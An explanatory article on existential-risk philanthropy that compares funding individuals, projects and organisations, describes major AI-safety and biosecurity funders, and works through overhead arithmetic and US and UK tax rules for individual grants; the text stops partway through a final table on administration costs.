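# Funding individuals or organisations in existential-risk philanthropy, and how donors judge whom to fund

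## Donors, recipients and kinds of grant

Existential-risk philanthropy is private giving that aims to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but can never recover, for example under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Many funders use a broader term, global catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy, which would be a global catastrophe even if humanity later recovered fully. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the area, concentrates on risks from advanced AI and bioengineering. Much of the public record on existential-risk donors comes from AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing such catastrophes.

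A donor to a malaria charity can at least estimate the cost per death averted. In randomised trials, researchers have compared child deaths in villages that received insecticide-treated bednets with those in villages that did not. The donor can combine those results with the local death rate and the number of nets the charity hands out. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, can use such estimates to compare very different programmes against a single cost-effectiveness threshold.

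No controlled trial can test whether a grant reduces the risk of human extinction. Extinction has never happened, so there is no death rate to start from, and nobody can compare a group of treated worlds with an untreated group. If a grant cut the chance of catastrophe this century from 10 per cent to 9.999 per cent, the world would almost certainly look the same as it would have without the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the best-known source of small grants in this area, once estimated that a million dollars pays for about ten person-years of work at typical stipends of around $100,000, or for 200,000 to 250,000 delivered bednets. A donor can estimate how many lives the nets would save, but doing the same for ten years of research means guessing at nearly every step.

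Donors can't measure how a grant changes the chance of catastrophe, so they rely on indirect signs of success such as published papers, job offers and later funding. In August 2023 Manifund, a platform through which donors fund AI safety projects, channelled $143,000 to a new research group called Timaeus, its first funding. Timaeus later merged into an organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Treating the early grant as if it were a stake in a company, Manifund calculated that it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its programme of small expert-chosen grants had cost in total. That figure fairly reflects what a later funder was willing to pay, but it doesn't show whether the chance of catastrophe changed, which the later funder couldn't measure either.

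### A person, a project or an organisation

A donor can fund a person, a project or an organisation. An individual grant goes to a named person, who decides how to use it within agreed limits. A project grant must be spent on a described piece of work, whoever receives it. General support goes to an organisation, which may spend it as it sees fit.

Suppose a researcher, Marta, wants to spend a year working out how to detect an engineered virus in city sewage, and a donor has $100,000 to give. The terms below are typical, but a particular agreement may differ.

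| | The donor funds Marta | The donor funds the sewage project | The donor funds Marta's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how to spend the money | Marta, within the limits she agreed | Marta or her host, following a written plan and budget | The institute's director and board |
| Who may change the plan | Marta, who can switch to air sampling if the agreement covers biosecurity in general | The donor, whose consent any real change needs | The director, who can move Marta to other work or spend the money on rent |
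| What happens if Marta leaves | The work stops, and she returns or renegotiates whatever she has not spent | The host finds someone else to finish, or returns the balance | The institute keeps the money and may hire a replacement |

The donor has to judge something different in each column. A donor who funds Marta herself must trust her to notice if sewage turns out to be a dead end and to choose something better. A donor to the project mostly needs the plan to be sound, since other people could carry it out. A donor who gives general support needs confidence in the organisation's director, whom the donor may know much better than Marta or may never have met.

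Public grant lists often hide whether a donor is funding an organisation, a project or an individual. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists one charity, Lightcone Infrastructure, as the recipient of all three kinds of grant. The fund recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone's general support, $500,000 of it on condition that other donors matched it. It also recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, a project that Lightcone hosts, and $230,000 for research led by David Lorell. Lightcone was Lorell's fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that receives and administers money for people or projects without charity status. The fund will not recommend money to an independent researcher who has no fiscal sponsor. Anyone who read only the column of receiving charities would mistake Lorell's funding for a grant to an institution, though in substance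 it is a grant to an individual.

### Stipends, fellowships, prizes and gifts

Donors also choose when the money arrives and what the recipient owes in return. A stipend is an individual grant that pays living costs for a fixed period so that the recipient can work full time. For example, BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation that has recently become a major source of small grants, offers career transition grants to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. These grants generally start at $20,000 and go up to $200,000. The details come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of the field by Manifund, which is itself a funder. Some of the survey's figures are best guesses.

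A fellowship usually combines a stipend with a programme. Fellows compete for a limited number of places and join on set dates, often with a host or mentor. Someone on a stipend alone could work from home, while a fellow would more likely have to follow the programme's schedule but would have colleagues. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is recruiting up to three fellows in residence for 2027 at $160,000 each, with AI alignment and interpretability among its priority subjects.

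Prizes pay for finished work, so the donor can read it before deciding, while the researcher covers the living costs and bears the risk of failure until then. Researchers with savings or a salary can wait for a prize, but those choosing between research and a paid job often can't. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, has used both grants and prizes in 2026. Its first application round awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and it separately paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

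An unrestricted gift carries no plan, no agreed limits and no duty to report. Marta could use one to pay off her mortgage, while an individual grant for biosecurity would require her to work on biosecurity. General support resembles a gift, but the organisation that receives it must still follow its charitable mission and the law. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made BlueDot a general support grant of $25.6 million over three years. By the start of November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, about $7,000 each, nearly all of them in 2026. A donor who backs an organisation like this may end up funding hundreds of people chosen by its staff.

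### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and relies on Coefficient's, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient gave more than $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, including global health, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Manifund reports that it allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks alone for 2026. Coefficient's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. Its main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million in total. The mean is $1.7 million, though a few very large awards pull such a mean well above the typical grant. Staff usually find recipients through their own research. In September 2026, Coefficient handed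 its programme of career grants for individuals to BlueDot.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs rounds in which part-time evaluators use a method called the S-process to recommend grants, and wealthy donors pay for them. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supplied the money from the start, and Moskovitz joined him in 2026. In 2025 the fund recommended 88 grants totalling $34.33 million. They averaged about $390,000 and ranged from under $16,000 to just over $2 million. The main round of 2026 totalled $63.13 million across 115 grants.

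Manifund works on a smaller scale and mostly in public. Applicants post proposals on its website, where any donor can fund them. It also supports regrantors, who use their own judgement to make grants from a budget that a donor gives them. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 of these grants up to mid-2026, worth $5.1 million, or roughly $15,000 each, although several regrantors often contribute to the same project. With direct donations included, Manifund sent about $7 million to some 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026.

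The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, and closed in August 2026. It made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the centre's grantmaking arm. The average grant was about $42,000, which would cover five months of one person's time at the fund's own yardstick of $100,000 a year, though many grants did not pay stipends. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution was more than four and a half times the fund's lifetime total. The fund's giving fell well before it closed, from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's survey.

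EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place, with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and about $1 million to start. Grants typically fall between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Individuals, new organisations, and existing organisations with a new project can apply at any time. The new fund overlaps heavily with the old one, but donors can't simply judge it by the old fund's reputation. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, declines to rely on its earlier evaluation because the team and scope have changed, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. By November 1, 2026, the new fund had not published any of its grants.

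### Counterfactual impact and legibility

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. In October 2023 Joel Becker, one of Manifund's regrantors, paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and tested a leading AI model for signs of welfare. The grant probably doesn't deserve credit for all of that. Without it, Long might have found a job, dropped the subject and never started Eleos, or he might have started it anyway three months later, in which case the grant only made it happen three months sooner. Long called the money "absolutely clutch", which is evidence that it mattered, though as the recipient he has an interest in saying so. Manifund is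 less enthusiastic about the $335,000 its regrantors gave in 2023 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, because the money came after $2 million from other funders. It still counts the grant as a significant fraction of Apollo's early funding.

A grant's value also depends on what the recipient would do without it. EA Funds warns that applicants who can't get money in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job. A PhD in a relevant subject has some value, so a grant that replaces one achieves less than the full value of the research it funds. The grant's value also depends on whether another donor would have paid. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that most major funders had minimum grant sizes in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would have left someone like Marta with few other funders to approach. Its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New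 AI Fund* explains that by the time the fund closed, other grantmakers had set up high-volume programmes, including career transition grants. If BlueDot would have paid Marta anyway, a donor who funds her first mainly saves BlueDot money, and the donor's impact depends on what BlueDot does with that money.

Legibility is how easily an outsider can verify that a person or project is good, which is separate from whether they are good. Timaeus was hard to verify in August 2023, when it was just starting up and its first donors had little evidence and had to judge its founders more or less directly. Three years later, an outsider could point to an established organisation and a $160 million grant.

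EA Funds argues that donors who give alone tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, usually organisations with communications staff and established networks, and that these are disproportionately the ones that least need more money. It makes this argument in an appeal for donations to a fund, though it concedes that a well-connected donor may do better than its own staff. The argument is still plausible, because whatever makes a recipient easy for one donor to check also makes it easy for others, so the next gift is more likely to replace somebody else's. But an applicant without backers may be either a good opportunity that everyone has missed or someone whom better-informed funders have already considered and turned down. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher and regrantor, gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship in June 2025 partly because he was satisfied that it fell into a gap between existing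 funders. He had enough inside knowledge to tell the difference, whereas a donor new to the field usually has only the application to go on.

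## The argument for funding people instead of organisations

A donor who can't measure results may still be able to recognise an unusually capable person. The case for funding individuals starts from that hope and usually combines five claims:

1. A few people produce most of the value in a field, so money does more good when it goes straight to them.
2. People who are good at carrying out work are usually also good at choosing which problems to work on.
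3. A company that offers nothing useful goes bankrupt, while a nonprofit with unmeasurable goals can carry on for decades without finding out that it has failed.
4. Many people working independently make more varied bets than the staff of one institution, so it is more likely that one of them finds an idea that matters.
5. More of the donation pays for the recipient's thinking, and less for offices and administration.

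Supporters of funding people make an exception for organisations with measurable results, such as those that hand out bednets. They expect the argument to apply especially well to existential risk, where hardly anyone can predict which actions will help.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, puts a version of this into practice through his programme Emergent Ventures, which makes grants to individuals with ambitious ideas. When an interviewer asked how he differed from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, Cowen called himself "much more 'person first'". He sees a grant as an investment in the person, and thinks the recipient's understanding of what is important "will very often be better than mine".

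Cowen will consider almost any area that feels important, so he can keep funding a talented applicant even if she changes fields. An existential-risk donor has already chosen the goal and can defer to a grantee only on how to reach it, so the donor would have to stop funding Marta if she decided that opera mattered more.

### Talent and the choice of problems

The claim that a few people produce most of the value is largely a hunch. Supporters argue by analogy that a donor who wants more great musicians would do better to pay the best graduates than to give to music schools. If the claim is true, funding individuals could produce much more per dollar. Suppose an institute spends $150,000 a year on each of ten researchers, and one of them produces ten times as much as each of her colleagues. A year of general support costs $1.5 million and pays for 19 units of output. Funding the most productive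 researcher directly might cost $110,000 for 10 units, about seven times as much output per dollar.

But the institute already pays her, so unless the grant changes what she does, it only saves the institute her salary. The argument is stronger for someone like Rob Long, who would have spent those five weeks of 2023 applying for jobs.

The donor also has to find the star. Cowen told Walker, in *Talent Is That Which Is Scarce*, that he was "not very sure" of his ability to pick the best, though he was extremely enthusiastic about his bets as a whole. That is reasonable for someone who makes many grants, since a few great successes can make up for the rest, but a donor who can afford only two stipends has much less room for error.

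Some valuable people are also hard to fund outside an organisation. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, argues that a good head of operations may let an organisation take on several more researchers. It also points to a shortage of research managers, who needn't be great researchers themselves. A head of operations on a stipend would have little to do without an organisation to run. A donor who looks only for brilliant individuals will probably miss such people, even though those individuals may depend on them.

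An individual grant leaves the choice of problem to the recipient, so it matters even more whether people who execute well also choose good problems. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field. It distinguishes "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established research agenda, from "connectors", who create new lines of research. Most of the organisations wanted iterators. They also described a shortage of research taste, the ability to spot promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance. MATS calls this perhaps the most essential and elusive skill.

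If execution and taste were as closely related as the person-first argument assumes, an organisation could hire people for execution and they would have good taste too. The interviews don't measure how closely the two are related, and good executors may still have better taste than average. But a donor who sees that someone writes excellent code has learned only a little about whether she will pick the right project.

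On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cowen agreed that existential risk matters much more than almost anyone thinks, but said that effective altruists' ability to limit the risk from advanced AI "might basically be zero". Yet he is struck by how many of the smartest applicants to Emergent Ventures have absorbed the movement's ideas, according to his own podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2022). So some very able people share the ideas of a movement that he thinks may be wasting its effort on AI risk. A donor who already agrees with the field's priorities will feel less conflict between admiring applicants' ability and doubting their cause, but will also be less likely to notice when a recipient has chosen badly.

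People may misjudge themselves too. In an earlier episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, Cowen argued that most people know their weaknesses fairly well but often don't know their strengths. He advised them to invest more in friends and peers who could help. Someone who does so may choose better problems than she would alone, and an organisation is one place to find such peers.

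Supporters also cite science funding, where some programmes that back researchers instead of projects have produced more novel and influential papers. That evidence comes from fields where other scientists can check and cite results. It is also unclear whether the papers were better because researchers could choose their own problems or because they had longer deadlines, which often come with that freedom.

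### Feedback

William MacAskill, a philosopher and a leader of effective altruism, gave Cowen an example of a nonprofit that outlived its original purpose. ScotsCare began in the early seventeenth century to help poor Scots in London, when many Scots were migrating there. It still does so four hundred years later, though MacAskill thinks this no longer makes quite as much sense. Such a charity faces no pressure comparable to losing customers that would force it to reconsider.

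If the work goes badly, a donor can decline to renew a stipend when it runs out. Closing an organisation is harder because its staff would lose their jobs, and the people who decide whether it should continue may be their friends. Cowen has kept Emergent Ventures free of dedicated staff partly so that he can shut it down easily.

An individual can also go a long time without useful feedback. If Marta works from home and misunderstands her sewage data in February, she may not find out before her money runs out in December. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested to Cowen that people who don't want to work will drift towards fields where nobody can measure output, and Cowen agreed. That would apply to a year of unsupervised research at least as much as to a job at a nonprofit.

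Donors often get no feedback on their decisions. *A donor's biggest decision* argues that bad philanthropists don't suffer for their mistakes as bad entrepreneurs do. Without that feedback, a donor may keep funding a failing institute, or keep choosing the same sort of person when the individuals he funds are failing.

Individual grants do limit the damage from a bad funding decision. A bad stipend often runs out within months, while a failing institute with 40 employees will look for more money. Colleagues can catch mistakes earlier by reading drafts. Whether they do depends on the organisation, and a large one can have so many layers of management that nobody feels responsible for the research.

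### What colleagues and mentors add

Many people in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, believe that most researchers do worse work alone than in a university, nonprofit or company. The interviews by MATS Research suggest that one reason is a shortage of senior people to supervise the many talented junior researchers entering the field. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more.

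Independent researchers have to find that help informally or do without it. This problem may be growing as AI systems write more of the code. According to MATS, experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and build software that someone later has to rewrite. A junior researcher working alone can now produce a lot of bad code with no one to point out its flaws.

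Some work is hard to do outside an institution. A safety measure in a commercial AI model has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and MATS concludes that nobody can study this properly from outside the leading AI companies. In policy, much of the necessary knowledge comes from working in or near government. Advocates also benefit from an organisation's name, even if it has only one member, whereas researchers can more easily publish under their own names.

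MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It chose which organisations to approach, held fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, and spoke mostly to people who lead or hire for teams. Independent researchers might have given a different account. MATS also trains people for the jobs in question and was asking for donations when it published the findings. Still, its account of the mentor shortage is credible, partly because such a shortage doesn't help the case for a programme that brings more junior people into the field.

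The shortage also affects who applies for individual grants. Organisations that can't supervise juniors hire people who already work well alone. The applicants they turn away are more likely to need supervision, and a stipend doesn't provide it. On this account, individual grants may often go to the people least suited to independent work.

Hiring isn't reliable enough to find every excellent researcher. MATS's interviewees said that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to separate independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, from unpublished figures, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Reviewers may also have very little time for each application. With so many applicants rejected, some excellent people must be among them.

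One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund saw individual grants as a way to support such people until organisations had room for them. He guessed that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30 per cent a year while still mentoring their staff properly. At 10 per cent, an organisation takes about seven years to double its staff, and at 30 per cent less than three. He expected this growth to overtake the supply of new people within three to seven years, after which the fund would give a smaller share of its grants to individuals. But the supply has kept growing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of people graduating from research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500.

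Other people in the field doubt that organisations improve alignment research. They argue that jobs at AI companies have led many alignment researchers into work that mostly makes AI systems more capable, and that academic posts have pushed others into chasing prestige. One researcher whose work had seemed promising joined an AI company and ended up writing a document to persuade colleagues about which research was important. A sympathetic observer thought this was better than making AI more capable, but it wasn't the research that had seemed promising.

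These critics accept that many independent researchers make no progress and that organisations produce work more steadily. But they think a large part of that work does more harm than good, because people who don't know how to proceed on a hard research problem end up doing ordinary machine-learning engineering. They credit independent researchers and very small organisations with most of the best work. Their examples include Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which they described as teams of three or four people.

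People are similarly divided over universities. The fund manager who estimated growth rates thought most additional junior people should do a PhD on any AI topic with a good supervisor, then move to more important work three to five years later. Others worry that graduate school is often demoralising and can distract people from the problem they came to solve.

Both camps rely on personal observation, and they partly disagree about what counts as good research. A company might make someone a far better engineer while moving her away from the work the donor cares about. But the critics' best examples are themselves very small organisations. These examples support funding a small team with a clear purpose at least as well as they support paying someone to work alone.

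The line between funding a person and funding an organisation can be thin. jefftk observes in *Poorly Organized Thoughts on Funding* that the boundaries between effective altruist organisations are fluid, with many people affiliated with several at once. A researcher on a stipend may have regular collaborators and a borrowed desk, but she has no manager who can tell her what to work on. A donor who values her judgement may see that as an advantage.

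An organisation's ability to replace someone who leaves matters most for work that has to continue, such as weekly tests of a city's sewage for new viruses. It matters less when the donor is paying for one person's unusual idea, since the replacement probably wouldn't have it. If someone with an individual grant quits halfway through, their expertise leaves with them.

### How varied the bets are

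Suppose ten researchers each have a 5 per cent chance of finding an idea that greatly reduces some risk. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If all ten rely on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the probability is only 5 per cent.

The expected number of successes is 0.5 in both cases. Variety therefore helps only if the first success is worth much more than the tenth. That is probably true of a discovery that anyone can use once it is public, but it is less true of routine work such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities, where ten competent testers can each examine a different model.

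Employees of one research organisation often share assumptions. MATS Research notes that most AI safety organisations start with one person who has a new agenda, and everyone else works on that agenda. If the founder is wrong about the way dangerous AI systems will behave, the organisation's experiments may be of little use, even if they are done well.

Ten individuals aren't necessarily more varied. If they fall into two camps of five, and the members of each camp succeed or fail together, the probability of at least one success drops from 40 per cent to just under 10. That could easily happen when one small circle funds them all, because they may have attended the same fellowships and learned the field from the same people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts only a few dozen grantmakers in AI safety worldwide. Even Cowen, who isn't part of effective altruism, finds its ideas common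 among his best applicants.

People without a boss don't necessarily think independently either. Tenure protects academics from dismissal, but Cowen thinks they remain cautious because universities select conformists and never train them to take risks. If he is right, a donor who wants varied bets has to look for people who already disagree with one another. The donor could also support several institutions with opposing views, which might produce more variety than giving stipends to ten people from the same social network.

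### When overhead decides the matter

Organisations have to keep accounts, rent offices and publicise themselves to donors. Paying someone directly avoids much of this, though it brings some legal overhead.

Suppose a researcher earns $100,000 whether she works for an organisation or on an individual grant. Other costs add 50 per cent to her salary at the organisation and 10 per cent on the grant (both percentages are illustrative). A year of her research then costs $150,000 inside the organisation and $110,000 outside it, so $1.65 million pays for 11 employees or 15 independent researchers. The organisation is the better choice if it raises each person's output by more than 15/11 − 1, or about 36 per cent. In general, the threshold is (1 + *a*)/(1 + *b*) − 1, where *a* is the organisation's other costs as a share of salary and *b* is the same share for the individual grant.

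A good supervisor could plausibly make that much difference to a beginner. Suppose Marta, working alone, would lose four months of the year to a dead end, but a supervisor would spot it after one. She would get 11 useful months instead of eight, a gain of 37.5 per cent. An experienced researcher who already has good collaborators would probably gain much less.

The threshold depends heavily on the costs that the donor puts in:

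| Assumption | Cost inside the organisation | Cost outside it | Gain in output the organisation must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $150,000 | $110,000 | 36% |
| The organisation has a spare desk and adds only 15% | $115,000 | $110,000 | 5% |
| The independent researcher needs a desk and computing, so the grant adds 30% | $150,000 | $130,000 | 15% |
| The employee takes up a tenth of the time of a mentor who costs $300,000 a year | $180,000 | $110,000 | 64% |
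| The organisation pays a salary of $120,000, and the independent researcher accepts $80,000 | $180,000 | $88,000 | 105% |

The difference in pay matters more than any of the overheads in the table. Some of that saving may be illusory, since a researcher who accepts $80,000 may be relying on personal savings and unable to do so for long. The mentor's time may also be worth more than her salary. If senior researchers are as scarce as MATS reports, each hour of supervision takes an hour from research that few other people could do.

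The calculation also treats everyone's output as equal, which few people on either side of the debate believe. Suppose each of the 11 employees produces one unit and ten of the 15 independent researchers produce nothing. The remaining five would need to average 2.2 units each to match the organisation. Ordinary researchers would probably struggle to do that, but it is quite possible if a few people produce most of the value.

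Harmful work would change the result even more. Suppose three of the 11 employees drift into making AI systems more dangerous, and each cancels out the good done by one colleague. The organisation's total falls from 11 units to five. Fifteen independent researchers who do no harm could match that with a third of a unit each. A donor who takes this possibility seriously should spend more time finding out what an organisation's staff work on than comparing its overhead with that of a stipend.

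### Large and small donors

Small grants take up a lot of staff time for the money they move. If Coefficient Giving's main AI fund had made grants of the Long-Term Future Fund's average size in 2025, it would have needed about 7,700 of them instead of 189. Even if each took only one working day to assess, one person would need more than 30 years to assess them all.

Another manager of the Long-Term Future Fund explained why he tended to prefer small individual grants. He said that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, rarely made them, and that many private donors avoided individuals and new organisations because gifts to recipients without charity status often weren't tax-deductible. The Centre for Effective Altruism had already set up a way to make such grants tax-deductible, and the fund's managers knew enough people to gather references quickly on applicants with no track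 record.

He also gave reasons that had less to do with other donors. He thought that much of the intellectual work on the long-term future suited individuals or small teams, because many people needed to explore different directions and could share their results online without an organisation. He also thought that the fund was better at judging people and small projects than organisations, which took somewhat different skills to judge. People with experience of giving disagree about whether individuals are easier to assess in general.

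The manager added that without Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, his fund would have given much more of its money to established organisations. His preference depended partly on what other donors were already doing, so it isn't evidence that individuals are the better investment in general. It is also a less useful guide now that BlueDot Impact makes hundreds of small grants.

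Some projects need a large donor from the beginning. For example, one proposed engineering organisation would collect and manage data on biological risks, and projects of this type might cost $10 million to $100 million a year. Separate stipends wouldn't produce such an organisation, because its parts would have to work together. When there is only one large funder, founders may avoid such plans and build organisations that work well at a small size, because they can't count on funding to grow.

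Small donors sometimes ask why they should fund anything that the largest donor has passed over. The question makes sense for something like CEPI, a $3.5 billion programme to develop vaccines against future pandemics, because a large funder's staff will have heard of it and may have good reasons for not funding it. It makes much less sense for a $600 plane ticket that nobody has asked those staff to buy. Ben Pace, commenting on Bensinger's *Ben Hoffman's donor recommendations* (2018), said that he used part of his money to fly people to places where they could work on interesting projects and to help pay for workshops.

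Cowen also thinks that foundations make too many large grants and too few small ones, though he admits he has no data to show it. *A donor's biggest decision* says there is little harm in giving a few dollars to a friend's charity, but argues that anyone who gives significant sums should have someone else assess most of their donations. Both views allow a small donor to pay for a friend's flight. A programmer who has worked with Marta for three years may know more about her than a foundation could learn from an application form, but he probably knows much less about the hundred other people who could use the money.

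## Legal and administrative costs of paying individuals

If the programmer who knows Marta wants to pay her $60,000 for a year of sewage research, he can send her the money the same day. But in the United States he can't deduct it from his taxable income, as he usually could if he gave the same sum to a charity. If his marginal tax rate is 30 per cent, the deduction would save him $18,000.

When a charity gives money to another charity, the recipient already has a legal duty to spend it on charitable purposes, and its board and accounts help outsiders check that it does. An individual has no board and could spend the money on a holiday, so a charity that pays an individual has to do the checking itself.

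### The rules in the United States and Britain

US donors can't deduct gifts to specific individuals, however needy or worthy, according to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) guide *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*. Giving the money to a charity with instructions to pass it on to a particular person doesn't make it deductible, because the charity has to be free to choose who benefits. Church Law & Tax's *Charitable Contributions* describes a relief fund that paid $50 a month to 25 families picked at random from a list. The IRS let donors deduct their gifts to the fund because the donors had no influence over which families it picked.

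This rule is awkward for donors who take the person-first approach, like the programmer, who is giving only because he knows Marta. He can recommend her to a charity, but the charity must be free to refuse.

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face stricter rules. Section 4945 of the tax code penalises them for grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes unless the grants meet the conditions in subsection (g). According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, the foundation must choose recipients on an objective and nondiscriminatory basis, using a procedure the IRS has approved in advance. The grant must also be a scholarship or fellowship, a prize, or money for a purpose such as achieving a specific objective, producing a report or improving the recipient's skills. Marta's stipend would probably qualify under the last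 of these.

Objective selection ordinarily means choosing from a reasonably large group by criteria related to the grant's purpose. The regulations also let a foundation pick one person who is exceptionally qualified, but it can't favour someone for being related to its founder. The IRS has ruled that a trust that gave preference to its founder's relatives did not award scholarships objectively.

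Applying for IRS approval costs $3,500, according to the accounting firm RSM's *2026 annual revenue procedures for exempt organizations* (2026). A foundation normally pays this once, because the approval also covers later programmes with similar procedures. In 2024 the IRS approved one foundation's plan to fund individuals doing neuroscience research. The foundation had described its publicity, selection committees, reporting requirements and response to misused money, according to a summary of the IRS's *Determination Letter 202430011* (2024).

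After paying Marta, the foundation must get a progress report from her at least once a year, and investigate if she doesn't send one or seems to be misusing the money. It must also keep records of how it assessed her and whether she has ties to the foundation, according to the IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants*.

A foundation that paid Marta without an approved procedure would owe a tax of 20 per cent of the grant, or $12,000. A manager who knowingly agreed to the payment without reasonable cause would owe another 5 per cent, or $3,000. If the foundation failed to correct the mistake, the IRS could charge it a further 100 per cent, or $60,000. These penalties may discourage foundations that rarely fund individuals from doing so at all.

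A private foundation can avoid most of the legal and administrative work of paying individuals by giving to a public charity, which typically raises money from many donors. The IRS's *Taxable Expenditures of Private Foundations* (1999), an older staff manual, explains that the law discourages foundations from paying individuals without prior approval, and from paying organisations other than public charities without adequate supervision.

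Public charities don't need advance approval to pay individuals directly, but they need to keep control of the money and keep good records. In *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956), the IRS tells charitable foundations to record each recipient's name and address, the amount, the purpose, how the recipient was chosen, and any relationship between the recipient and the people who run or fund the foundation. Public charities use the same list as a guide.

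The IRS revoked one charity's tax-exempt status after finding that it had passed on tuition payments for foreign schools and paid "stipends" without adequate records. According to a summary of the IRS's *Determination Letter 201539032* (2015), the charity had no written applications, progress reports or procedure for recovering misspent money. These failings are much more serious than a missing form, so the case shouldn't worry a charity that runs an ordinary grant programme.

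A British charity can pay individuals without advance approval if doing so furthers its charitable purposes, and its trustees should be able to show that the payments did. Under Gift Aid, the charity can claim 25p from the government for every £1 that an eligible UK taxpayer donates, which turns £60,000 into £75,000, but a gift made directly to Marta doesn't qualify.

### One stipend from donor to recipient

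A fiscal sponsor can take on much of this work. Suppose a US charity sponsors Marta's research and keeps an illustrative 10 per cent of donations as its fee. The programmer must give $66,667 for her to receive $60,000. If he can deduct the full amount at 30 per cent, the gift costs him $46,667 after tax, compared with $60,000 if he gave to her directly.

The sponsor must first decide whether the research furthers its own charitable purposes and whether Marta is suited to do it. If the donor were a private foundation, it could also avoid the rules on individual grants by giving through the sponsor, as long as it didn't earmark the money for Marta and the sponsor chose the recipient independently. The foundation may expect her to benefit, but it can't have an agreement that lets it choose her.

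Marta and the sponsor then sign an agreement, which would typically state the grant's purpose, dates and amount, how far she can change her plans, and what happens to unspent money. The sponsor checks her identity and bank details and might pay $30,000 at the start and $30,000 after a short report in month six. At the end she writes a report on what she did, and the sponsor keeps it in case the IRS asks.

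If Marta lives abroad, she may also have to fill in an American tax form. When Kyle asked on an online forum for help with such a form, another grant recipient replied that filling it in had been confusing and time-consuming, partly because of their unusual tax situation.

Marta may also owe tax on the stipend. According to EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?*, many countries tax a grant that is someone's main income, typically as self-employment income, and leave the recipient to declare it. The rules vary enough that advice can be worth paying for. One recipient of a Long-Term Future Fund grant consulted a lawyer and learned that the grant was tax-exempt, although staff had said that many recipients pay tax.

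In the United States, a self-employed person pays Social Security and Medicare tax of 15.3 per cent on 92.35 per cent of net earnings. On $60,000, that is about $8,480 before any income tax. An employee earning the same amount would pay $4,590, and the employer would match it. If a grantee's $60,000 stipend counts as a fellowship instead of payment for services, she may owe only income tax, which could save her more than a month and a half of her stipend.

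*Grantees how do you structure your finances and career* asks whether a $50,000 grant is better or worse than a $50,000 salary. The grant is usually worse if the recipient counts as self-employed, because she also has to buy her own benefits. If Marta pays the $8,480 and spends $7,000 on health insurance, she has about $44,500 left before income tax, roughly what she would keep from a $48,000 salary at an employer that paid for her insurance. An employer might also contribute to her pension and pay her while she was ill. It would deduct her taxes through payroll, whereas on a stipend she has to set money aside and file the forms herself.

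A foreign researcher may also need an employer to get a visa. US employers can sponsor skilled workers for H-1B visas, which tie the holder to the sponsoring employer. A donor who only pays a stipend can't sponsor one, and a researcher who already has an H-1B could lose her right to stay if she left her job to take the stipend. Some fiscal sponsors hire researchers, which can solve the problem but brings back much of the overhead of an organisation.

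### Why small grants cost more to administer

Much of the work behind a grant hardly depends on its size. Someone has to read the application, check that the purpose is charitable, draft the agreement, make the payment and read the report. Suppose this takes 20 hours of staff time at $75 an hour, or $1,500:

| Size of grant | Staff hours per $100,000 granted | Cost as a share of the grant |
|---|---|---|
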